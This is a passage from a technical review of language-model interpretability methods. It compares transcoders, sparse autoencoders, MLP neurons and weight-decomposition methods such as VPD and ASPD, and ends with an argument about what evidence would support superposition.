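$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_d^{\,l' \to l} z^{l'}, \qquad \sum_{l} \lVert y^l - \hat{y}^{\,l} \rVert_2^2$$

One latent can then represent a computation that the model spreads over several layers, which makes circuits shorter, but good reconstruction is difficult. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, with 32,768 latents per layer and 360 active per token in total. Their best method left an average of 27% of the variance unexplained. A version limited to ten active latents per layer left more than 40% unexplained in layers 15 to 19.

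### Transcoders against sparse autoencoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both methods on the same MLP layers with the same 8 billion tokens of text. The SAEs rebuilt the MLP's output from itself, and the transcoders predicted it from the MLP's input. The paper also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a plain linear map from input to output:

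$$\hat{y} = W_d\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_d$$

The researchers scored about 500 latents from each dictionary by fuzzing, the test that Heap and colleagues used. They also inserted each dictionary into the model and measured how much the model's loss rose. The table gives results with 32 active latents.

| Model | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
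|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders did better on both measures in every model, and Paulo and colleagues recommend them over SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

The gain in fuzzing scores does not depend on the skip connection, since plain transcoders scored 85.4% on Pythia-160M. The gain in loss requires it, because plain transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs did, by 1.23% against 1.10% with 32 active latents and 1.46% against 0.79% with 64. An SAE cannot have a skip connection, because it reconstructs its own input and a linear map could copy that input perfectly. In Gemma 2 2B, the skip connection is a dense matrix of about 5.3 million numbers that no latent describes. Part of the skip transcoder's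 advantage in faithfulness therefore comes from a component that nobody has interpreted, and Paulo and colleagues leave its analysis to future work.

The SAEs in the Gemma comparison also seem to have been weak. They explained only 17 to 22% of the variance in the four layers tested, while the skip transcoders explained 67 to 82%. In a later study described below, Ye and colleagues report that a public Gemma Scope SAE for the MLP output of a nearby layer explains about 70%. The interpretability result for Pythia-160M is more convincing because the SAEs for that model mostly explained more than 75%.

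Fuzzing ignores write directions, as does the automated interpretation score in Chanin's audit. The higher scores therefore support the usefulness claim for people who want readable components, but they provide little evidence about recovery.

### The neurons as a baseline

A transcoder has the same form as an MLP, with latents in place of neurons, but it has more components and fewer of them are active at once. It is worth training only if it beats the neurons, which need no training and reproduce the MLP's output exactly.

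In the 2023 comparison described earlier, individual dimensions of the residual stream did no better than random directions. Nothing in a transformer's design favors those axes. Neurons inside the MLP are different, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed how much this choice matters. They looked for circuits behind subject-verb agreement, such as predicting "are" after "The parents", in Llama 3.1 8B. The quantity of interest, $m$, is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. For a circuit $C$, they set every component outside it to its average value and computed

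$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component averaged out. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does the whole job. They also averaged out the circuit and kept everything else. The same ratio, which they call completeness, should then be 0.

Circuits built from MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, the baseline in earlier studies, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Replacing integrated gradients, the usual method of scoring each component's importance, with RelP closed the remaining gap. Integrated gradients averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. RelP treats each nonlinear operation as a fixed linear one for the given input, so it needs only one backward pass to compute the scores.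 With RelP, about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

These circuits have few neurons but many connections. When Arora and colleagues kept only selected connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

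A case study suggests that some of the neurons have clear roles. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group produced the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state. The hand-picked neurons are easier to interpret than the average one, but the interventions are direct evidence that the model uses them.

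Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, scored neurons on SAEBench as if they were SAE latents. On sparse probing at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the neurons scored 0.827, the SAE 0.846 and a transcoder 0.854. On Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons scored 0.876 and the SAE 0.879.

These neurons are not sparse, because any number of them can be active on a token. When the researchers kept only the ten most active neurons, the probing scores fell to 0.768 and 0.832. Untrained versions of the two models scored 0.798 and 0.837, apparently with all their neurons kept. The ten neurons also explained only 16% and 24% of the variance in the MLP's output. Matching an SAE on probing is therefore not a demanding test, and the neurons pass it only when many of them are active.

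Ye and colleagues also compared transcoder latents with the neurons of the same layer and found that most latents had no similar neuron. They suggest that the transcoder may be creating new features instead of reproducing the MLP's own. But the finding is also consistent with the transcoder recovering the MLP's features, because if neurons are polysemantic, a dictionary that separates their meanings should contain directions that don't match any single neuron.

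### Transcoder latents that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) looked more closely at this overlap in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Shabalin had also worked on the 2025 paper that favored transcoders.

To compare a latent with a neuron, they needed a read direction for each neuron. In current models this takes some work, because each neuron multiplies two readings of the input:

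$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot x, \quad u = w_{\mathrm{up}} \cdot x$$

Here $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. When the neuron is strongly active, the gradient of $a$ with respect to $x$ is therefore about

$$u\,w_{\mathrm{gate}} + g\,w_{\mathrm{up}}$$

If $u$ and $g$ are similar in size, this points along $w_{\mathrm{up}} + w_{\mathrm{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and along $w_{\mathrm{up}} - w_{\mathrm{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two components, one for each sign. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, which gives 20,480 components.

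A neuron feature is a transcoder latent whose read and write directions both closely match those of one sign-split neuron, with cosines above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the experiment. In most of the transcoders, these latents form a separate cluster. They are a minority of the dictionary but activate more than ten times as often as other latents on average. In the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders two thirds of the way through the model, they make up 6% of the dictionary and 58% of all activity in the 1B model, and 37% of the dictionary and 83% of all activity in the 27B model.

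Those shares come from one layer of each model and use the looser threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model's layers, neuron features account for 14% to 59% of activity, and for more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. "About half of late-layer activity" is a fair summary for many of these transcoders but not all. In the first half of the layers, the share is usually lower, ranging from 10% to 46%.

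A neuron's activation usually predicts when its matching latent fires. In a sample of pairs with similar write directions, the median AUC was 0.977, though 29% of the pairs scored below 0.7. The good predictions came mostly from pairs whose read directions also matched, which supports requiring both directions to match.

### Do the other latents match the computation?

The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. For a transcoder it is a sum over the active latents,

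$$J = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

with $d_i$ the write direction and $e_i$ the read direction. The MLP's Jacobian is a similar sum over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine between the two matrices, treating each as one long vector, and call this Jacobian alignment. This test can expose a transcoder that predicts well by reading the wrong feature.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone both had an alignment of about 0.3, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. In the late layers of several Gemma models, the most active MLP neurons did better than the transcoder by 0.1 to 0.2 with the same number active per token.

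A latent that merges neurons can score as well on this test as one that copies a single neuron, even though the MLP's Jacobian is built from neurons. For example, suppose two active neurons have perpendicular read directions $r_1, r_2$ and perpendicular write directions $w_1, w_2$, all of length 1, so that $J = w_1 r_1^\top + w_2 r_2^\top$. A latent that copies the first neuron has a cosine of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ with $J$, and so does a latent that reads $(r_1 + r_2)/\sqrt2$ and writes $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt2$. The low alignment of the other latents is therefore evidence that most of them don't describe the MLP's local behavior, even as combinations of neurons.

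However, an alignment of 0.3 is low for the transcoder as a whole. Shabalin and Piotrowski also note that the test is only first-order, so it doesn't show whether the transcoder and the MLP would react alike to larger interventions.

Their study of arithmetic includes such an intervention, and it gives a less clear result. Llama-3.1-8B does much of its addition with 28 neurons in one layer, and disabling them cuts its accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. A public transcoder for that layer has 87 latents that write to the same subspace. The write directions of 63 latents closely match those of the neurons, and the other 24 match only loosely. Removing the contributions of the 63 cuts accuracy to 75.2%, and removing those of all 87 cuts it to 30.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 artifacts of training, because removing them alone has no noticeable effect. But removing them along with the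 63 lowers accuracy much further than removing the 63 alone, so they seem to carry information that the model needs once the 63 are gone.

### Which latents survive retraining

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random initialization. They counted a latent as stable if the other run had a latent whose read and write directions both had cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

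| Latents in the dictionary | Stable latents | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 32 times larger only a little more than doubled the number of stable latents. With a million latents, about 22,000 were stable, slightly more than the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons. Fewer than half of those 22,000 were neuron features, so the two sets are not the same.

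SAEs show the same pattern, which may help explain the seed disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found. In a pair of SAEs with 262,144 latents, trained on the MLP output of the same layer, 83% of the neuron features in one SAE reappeared in the other, compared with 1.2% of the remaining latents.

The result depends heavily on how the transcoders are trained. JumpReLU transcoders of about the same size, 262,000 latents, had 67,000 stable latents and only 13,000 neuron features. Even if every neuron feature was stable, at least 54,000 stable latents matched no neuron, which is more than twice the number of sign-split neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this in an appendix and offer no explanation. This finding weakens the paper's claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP. The unmatched latents might be real features that the MLP spreads over many neurons,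 or they might reflect regularities in the text, such as common word pairs, that any sparse dictionary would find. Stability alone can't distinguish these cases.

Short training may also have lowered the TopK counts. Going by the paper's settings, those transcoders were trained on about half a billion tokens, while Paulo and colleagues used 8 billion. With SAEs, longer training increased the overlap between seeds. In the TopK runs, the read directions of latents that were not neuron features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions, which means many had moved little. In the JumpReLU run that the researchers checked, the read directions of most active latents had turned far from where they started.

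Initializing the transcoder's read directions to those of the neurons raised the share of latents with a read direction close to some neuron's (cosine above 0.5) from 11% to 92%. Unexplained variance with 32 active latents rose only from 0.195 to 0.209. As with SAEs, very different dictionaries can fit almost equally well.

### What transcoders add

Transcoders have lower reconstruction error than individual neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, which is worse than guessing the mean. This also changed the model's next-token probabilities more than using transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence.

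Pruned neurons reached a lower KL than transcoders only after the researchers applied a learned linear map to the pruned MLP's output. They trained the map on reconstruction error and on KL itself. The transcoders do not seem to have been given such a map, so part of the neurons' lead may come from training on the metric used for the comparison. With the map alone, the neurons still had higher unexplained variance than the transcoders. Adding a skip connection from the layer's input reduced it further. As in the 2025 comparison, an uninterpreted dense linear map affects which method looks better.

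Neurons matched or beat transcoders on the 113 probing tasks in every model tested, by 0.01 to 0.07 in average AUC with one component per task. But the transcoders did better at detecting word pairs. The test used 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", and included texts with only one of the two words to make the task harder. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the best transcoder latent.

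The researchers then checked whether the selected component was about the word pair. The text on which the latent was most active contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0.0% for neurons. Probes with eight neurons still reached AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, so a probe can evidently detect a word pair without any neuron being devoted to it.

The 75.6% figure shows that transcoders can provide a component for a specific concept that neurons don't isolate, which helps anyone who wants to look such concepts up. It is weaker evidence that the MLP has a feature for each pair, because sparse training favors a latent for a common combination, as in the earlier "red triangle" example, whether or not the model treats the combination as a unit. The match rate also depends on the training recipe. On Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder matched the pair in 21.7% of cases and a plain TopK transcoder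 in 2.6%, though their AUCs were similar.

A smaller case study suggests how a transcoder can improve on polysemantic neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", another to color words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". One of the researchers' transcoders has latents that respond only to "red". A weighted sum of four neurons matches the write direction of one of these latents with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The transcoder appears to have found a meaning that the MLP spreads over several neurons, though Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence preliminary.

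Neurons are also easy to interpret only when they are strongly active. A language model could tell neurons apart about as well as transcoder latents when it was shown their strongest activations. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse on the neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also acknowledge that they studied base models, mostly on English text, ran no systematic human evaluation, and considered mainly strong activations. Their main results cover per-layer transcoders on models with ordinary dense MLPs. The comparison between transcoders and neurons may come out differently in mixture-of-experts models, where each token uses only a few of many small MLPs, because these models have far more neurons. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B, the selected neurons matched the word pair in 20.1% of cases.

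If individual neurons are good features, that is evidence against superposition among an MLP's neurons, since a layer with one feature per neuron does not require superposition. But it would also be evidence for superposition in the residual stream. In Gemma 3 4B, each MLP writes 10,240 neuron directions into a stream of 2,560 dimensions, four times as many as can be perpendicular. Unless many neurons write the same few features, the stream must hold more features than it has dimensions. This argument does not rely on a trained dictionary.

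## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

A neuron's input weights are a row of one weight matrix and its output weights are a column of another, so explaining a layer by its neurons already splits the model's weights. Parameter decomposition also splits the weights, but along directions that need not follow the neurons. It looks for parts such that only a few are needed on any one input. These parts have to add up to the model's existing weight matrices, whereas an SAE or a transcoder learns new directions and fits them to recorded activations.

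### Structure in the text and structure in the model

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that decomposing activations is likely to give "features of the activations, not features of the model". Activations depend on the text as well as the weights, so a pattern in them may come from the text alone. In an extreme case, Heap and colleagues found readable SAE latents in models that had learned nothing.

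Even a pattern that the model learned may not be the unit that later layers use. In the earlier example of a layer that represents shapes and colors, a large SAE returns latents such as "red triangle". If the next layer responds only to color, "red" is the better unit. If the next layer has a neuron for red triangles, the combination is a reasonable unit. The activations are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only these activations cannot distinguish the two.

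Transcoders avoid part of this problem, but a transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it imitates, so it can compute functions that the layer cannot.

### Four requirements

The most developed version of the method comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a project led from the interpretability company Goodfire. They require four things of a decomposition:

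1. The parts sum to the model's weights.
2. The model needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
3. On that input, one can remove the other parts in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth requirement, the whole network would count as a single part. The third rules out a lookup table, in which each text has its own small set of weights that reproduces the model's output on that text. One more part makes the total equal the model's weights. The model then needs only one part per text, and removing all the others at once doesn't change its output. But these parts don't explain how the model works, just as a dictionary with one latent per datapoint doesn't. Leaving some of the other parts in place would change the output, which violates the third requirement.

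In practice, researchers write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix that reads along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. Bushnaq and colleagues call it a subcomponent because a full part may combine several of them from different matrices. $\Delta$ is the original weight matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents.

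A separate network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$ on each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that one can remove it. Training tests these predictions by multiplying every subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

An important subcomponent always keeps its full strength, while an unimportant one can take any strength between 0 and 1, depending on $r_c$. The leftover $\Delta$ always counts as unimportant. The masked model should give nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original, and a penalty on the $g_c$ keeps the number of important subcomponents low.

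### A worked example

The three features from the earlier example, 120 degrees apart in a plane, show how this works. Suppose that exactly one is active at a time, and that a matrix with one row per feature feeds three ReLU neurons:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W d_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

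The ReLU turns the result for feature 1 into $(1, 0, 0)$. We can split $W$ into three subcomponents $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$, one for each row. On feature 1, the model needs only $P_1$. $P_2$ adds $-\tfrac12$ to the second neuron, and masking it scales this to a value between $-\tfrac12$ and 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 either way. The same is true of $P_3$ and the third neuron. The causal importances are therefore $(1, 0, 0)$, and the model needs one subcomponent per input. The decomposition has three subcomponents even though $W$ has rank 2.

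If we remove the ReLU, the three numbers become the model's output, and $P_2$ and $P_3$ matter on feature 1 because their $-\tfrac12$ reaches the output. In a plane, a read direction can be perpendicular to at most one of the three features, so the model needs each subcomponent for at least two of them. It therefore needs an average of at least 2 subcomponents per input with any set of three, compared with 4/3 with two.

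An SAE trained on the inputs would find three latents in both cases, because the inputs are the same. The weight decomposition gives three parts if the network treats the features separately, and two if it passes them all through one linear map. The number of parts depends on what the matrix computes, so it can differ from the number of input features.

The same matrix shows what happens when someone splits a part needlessly. Put the ReLU back, and suppose that feature 1 occurs in both legal and medical texts. Add a second copy of $P_1$, and mark one copy as important only on legal text and the other only on medical text. The total must still be $W$, so $\Delta = -P_1$. On a legal text, the first neuron's output is

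$$1 + m - m'$$

where $m$ is the mask on the medical copy and $m'$ is the mask on $\Delta$. Removing both gives the correct value of 1. With random masks the typical error is $\sqrt{1/6} \approx 0.41$, and in the worst case, with $m = 1$ and $m' = 0$, the output is 2. The training loss therefore penalizes the split.

### From attributions to adversarial masks

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. An attribution estimates how strongly one part of a network influences the output. The paper tested the method on three toy models. One stored features in superposition, one performed what the paper calls compressed computation, and one spread its representations over several layers. The paper listed the method's computing requirements, its sensitivity to training settings and the quality of its attributions among the things to improve.

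*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead trains a network to predict causal importance and tests its predictions with random masks. It also builds its parts from rank-one subcomponents, which saves a lot of memory because a part that spans all the weights takes as much memory as the model. For the 28 million weights in the language model described below, 38,912 full-size parts would require storing about 1.1 trillion numbers, while the same number of rank-one subcomponents requires about 121 million. In one toy model, all 50 subcomponents of the output matrices were active for every input feature, and the paper treats them as a single rank-50 part that copies its input. The matrix without a ReLU behaves similarly, since a linear map that treats all features alike does not split into one part per feature.

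Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the 2026 method, adds a search for the worst masks. Random masks can hide a fault because many small errors cancel. If 10,000 unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by 0.001, half of them up and half down, random masks change the output by about 0.03, but keeping only the upward ones changes it by 5. VPD finds such combinations by gradient ascent during training and adjusts the decomposition to reduce the damage they do. It also penalizes subcomponents that are often needed, which encourages training to split a subcomponent that has two unrelated functions. Some of the team's decompositions had contained subcomponents that did one thing when their reading was positive and another when it was negative.

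An unrestricted search for masks would be too strict a test. In a network with superposition, the unused parts interfere slightly with the output, and the search could make all of that interference add up on a single token. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore apply the same masks to every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition, so the search has to find faults that recur across texts.

### A small language model

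Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model with four layers, 768 dimensions and 67 million parameters, then used VPD to decompose all of its weight matrices except the embeddings. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were live, meaning their average causal importance exceeded one millionth. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents per token.

The original model's loss was 2.71. With only the subcomponents that had a causal importance above zero, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model reached after 12% of its training compute. With random masks the loss was 2.84, which the original reached after 27%. The decomposition is therefore incomplete, though it covers every layer at once. The GPT-4 dictionary mentioned in the first section reached about 10% on the same measure while replacing a single layer, but Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that models of such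 different sizes are hard to compare this way.

The third requirement holds only against a weak search for bad masks. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is possible, but do not know how much a decomposition needs.

The network that predicts causal importance is also large. It is a transformer with 2,048 dimensions that reads the activations of every layer and can use later tokens in the text. A linear output layer from 2,048 dimensions to 38,912 subcomponents would have about 80 million weights, more than the model it helps to explain. VPD's subcomponents are simple, but the rule for when the model needs them is more complex than the rule for a transcoder latent's activity, which usually depends on one read direction and one token's activation.

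Some of the subcomponents have clear roles. In the attention part of layer 1, where tokens collect information from earlier tokens, one subcomponent responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make tokens attend to those just before them, across several attention heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query subcomponents changed little, which is direct evidence that the model uses it. But the model needs these two on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, so they are not the rarely used, specialized components that sparse methods look for.

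Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one subcomponent that predicts emoticons, to make the model favor the letter "o" there. The edit worked, but LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. LoRA with only ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit on neighboring tokens, but not on text in general. The researchers say they picked an easy case, so the result only modestly supports the usefulness claim.

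### Comparing it with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model. They replaced all four MLP blocks at once and measured the rise in the model's loss. VPD raised the loss less at every level of sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active components per matrix, active components per MLP output or total active parameters.

However, they had trained VPD on the model's final output and the transcoders on each layer's output, so the test favored VPD. They then trained new transcoders on the final output too. Some read the original model's activations, and others read activations already altered by the transcoders in earlier layers. The table gives the rise in loss for the per-layer transcoders and for VPD.

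| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer had a general lead. The best transcoders did better than VPD when tested the way they were trained, and far worse otherwise. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less brittle, with a rise of 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place.

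A transcoder that had captured an MLP's computation would do about equally well in both tests. These transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for particular errors, so their low loss is poor evidence that they captured the computation. VPD's steadier performance is better evidence, but it comes partly from VPD's training, which partly removes components in many different patterns. Transcoders trained on a mixture of original and altered activations would be a fairer comparison.

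VPD and the layer-by-layer transcoders were about equally interpretable on intruder detection, a test in which a language model is given several texts on which a component is active and one on which it is not, and tries to pick out the odd one. Guessing is right 20% of the time. VPD matched the transcoders only after the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1, which seems reasonable because dropping those values raised the model's loss by only about 0.01. But intruder detection, like fuzzing, does not test write directions.

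### Larger dictionaries and feature splitting

Latents split in larger dictionaries, as the first section mentioned, and researchers call this feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD for it by training with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, from about 19,000 to about 156,000. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents (those active at least once per million tokens), and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. By contrast, the number of live transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size when the dictionaries went from about 4,000 to about 32,000 latents. The team reports the same pattern in every other model it has decomposed, including toy models with known mechanisms.

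This is an advantage over SAEs and transcoders, but the count still depends on the training settings as well as the model. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, setting the penalty on frequent use too low tends to give fewer subcomponents, each with several roles. A different penalty might therefore give a different plateau.

They also checked for splitting by comparing write directions between small and large dictionaries. For per-layer transcoders, 57% of the latents in the small dictionary had more than one match (a cosine above 0.5) in the large one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. The VPD figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit. Between VPD runs that differed only in their random start, the average cosine between a write direction and its best match was 0.48, so many subcomponents probably had no match to begin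 with.

### Live subcomponents and rank

VPD can use more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns. Bushnaq and colleagues allow this so that the method can find mechanisms that act on features in superposition, as in the worked example with the ReLU. Whether VPD does this in a trained model is an empirical question. The table gives the subcomponent counts for layer 1, where the rank of a matrix can be at most 768, its smaller dimension.

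| Matrices in layer 1 | Highest possible rank | Subcomponents available | Live subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 768 | 512 | 15 |
| Key | 768 | 512 | 48 |
| Value | 768 | 1,024 | 226 |
| Attention output | 768 | 1,024 | 97 |
| Both MLP matrices together | 1,536 | 6,656 | 462 |

No matrix in this layer has more live subcomponents than its highest possible rank, and the attention matrices have far fewer. The researchers made only 512 subcomponents available for the query and key matrices, so those counts could not have exceeded the maximum rank of 768. The query matrix's 15 live subcomponents each have rank one, so together they cover at most 15 of its 768 dimensions. According to the decomposition, the model almost never needs what the matrix does in the other dimensions.

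Layers 0 to 3 have 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472 live subcomponents respectively, spread over six matrices per layer. Layers 0 and 3 average about 600 per matrix, so a single MLP matrix there could have more than 768, its maximum rank. The whole model has 9,972 live subcomponents, about half of the matrices' combined maximum rank of 18,432.

These counts are much lower than those of typical SAE dictionaries, and they provide no evidence that this model's matrices perform more separate operations than they have dimensions. They do not rule out superposition, though, because two parts can carry three superposed features, as the matrix without a ReLU showed. Every subcomponent either reads from or writes to the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions, so the network as a whole uses about 13 read or write directions per dimension. Many of these directions may coincide or belong to different layers,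 so this argument for superposition is weaker than the similar one from neurons in the previous section.

### Is there one right decomposition?

The subcomponents change when researchers retrain VPD from another random start. The average cosine similarity with the best match was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions. It was 0.28 when both directions were compared together, far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. For transcoders trained on the final output, the average was 0.35 to 0.44. Transcoders trained layer by layer were much more consistent, at 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones.

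Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that consistency should matter much. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms. That is possible, but it would undermine the claim that VPD recovers a network's mechanisms, just as disagreement between seeds does for SAEs. Experimenters can check a decomposition of a toy model because they know its mechanisms. For a language model they can check only the four requirements, and VPD meets the third imperfectly.

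### Transcoders as a kind of weight decomposition

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argued that a transcoder is itself a form of parameter decomposition. Leave out the offsets, and let latent $c$ read along $e_c$ and write along $d_c$. The transcoder's prediction is then

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{c:\; e_c \cdot x > 0} d_c \,(e_c \cdot x) = \Big( \sum_{c\ \text{active}} d_c e_c^\top \Big)\, x$$

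Each latent is a rank-one matrix $d_c e_c^\top$, and the latent's activation determines whether that matrix is needed on a given token. If a transcoder imitates a single weight matrix $W$, the latents active on a token together replace $W$ for that token.

This version satisfies only part of the definition that Bushnaq and colleagues use. The latents are rank-one and few are active at once, but they need not sum to $W$, and nobody requires that the inactive ones be harmless when present. The matrix without a ReLU shows the difference. A transcoder with three latents, which read along $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ and write $Wd_1$, $Wd_2$ and $Wd_3$, predicts every output perfectly with one latent active. Yet its three latents sum to

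$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} W d_i d_i^\top = \tfrac32\, W$$

instead of $W$. It has found the three features in the input, although the matrix treats them all alike.

Cao and colleagues also propose their own method, ASPD. It trains a sparse dictionary on the model's activations and uses each latent to switch on or off one rank-one weight part, which has a separate read direction. They tested ASPD, a transcoder and VPD on one matrix from each of three models and measured interpretability by intruder detection. The VPD figures in brackets exclude causal importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend.

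| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 (0.53) | 0.20 (0.22) | 0.22 (0.26) |

VPD was close to chance on the two larger models. The researchers also tried to change one feature of the output by deleting selected parts of the weights, and choosing those parts with VPD worked no better than choosing them at random. On Qwen3-8B, deletions chosen with ASPD were 6.7 times as well targeted as random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

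This is the best evidence so far that VPD does not yet scale, but it comes from the designers of a rival method. Cao and colleagues used the same VPD settings for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues say that a new model usually needs fresh tuning of the sparsity penalty and both learning rates. Cao and colleagues tried a version that adjusts the sparsity penalty automatically, and it was no better, so poor tuning of that penalty is probably not the whole explanation. They also applied VPD to single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole network at once.

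ASPD's counts are much less informative than VPD's because the researchers choose the number of parts, keep about 32 active per token and use an extra loss to revive dead ones. The number of live parts therefore doesn't indicate how many the model needs. ASPD also drops the loss terms for the first and third requirements. When Cao and colleagues added a simplified, random version of the third to their transcoder, the transcoder's intruder score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.60 to 0.22. They still think the requirement may help prevent feature splitting, but call its wider benefits unclear.

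The researchers also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small and examined the name-completion task from earlier sections. Previous research had identified the attention heads that perform this task. ASPD found weight parts within those heads with matching roles, and removing one pair of them weakened the expected attention pattern. A known circuit is the closest thing to a ground truth in a real model. But the researchers knew which heads to look in, and the test does not show whether a different decomposition would have matched the circuit equally well.

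## Which results would favor superposition over other accounts

ASPD's weight parts matched a known circuit in GPT-2 Small, but a different decomposition might have matched it equally well. Similarly, sparse dictionaries do well on many tests, but this supports superposition only to the extent that they would have done worse on a model without it.

### The usual argument

People who infer superposition from the success of SAEs rely on an argument like this one:

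1. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, sparse overcomplete dictionaries will describe its activations better than other methods do.
2. They do describe them better.
3. No other account of how the model stores information predicts this.
4. So the model probably stores more features than it has dimensions.

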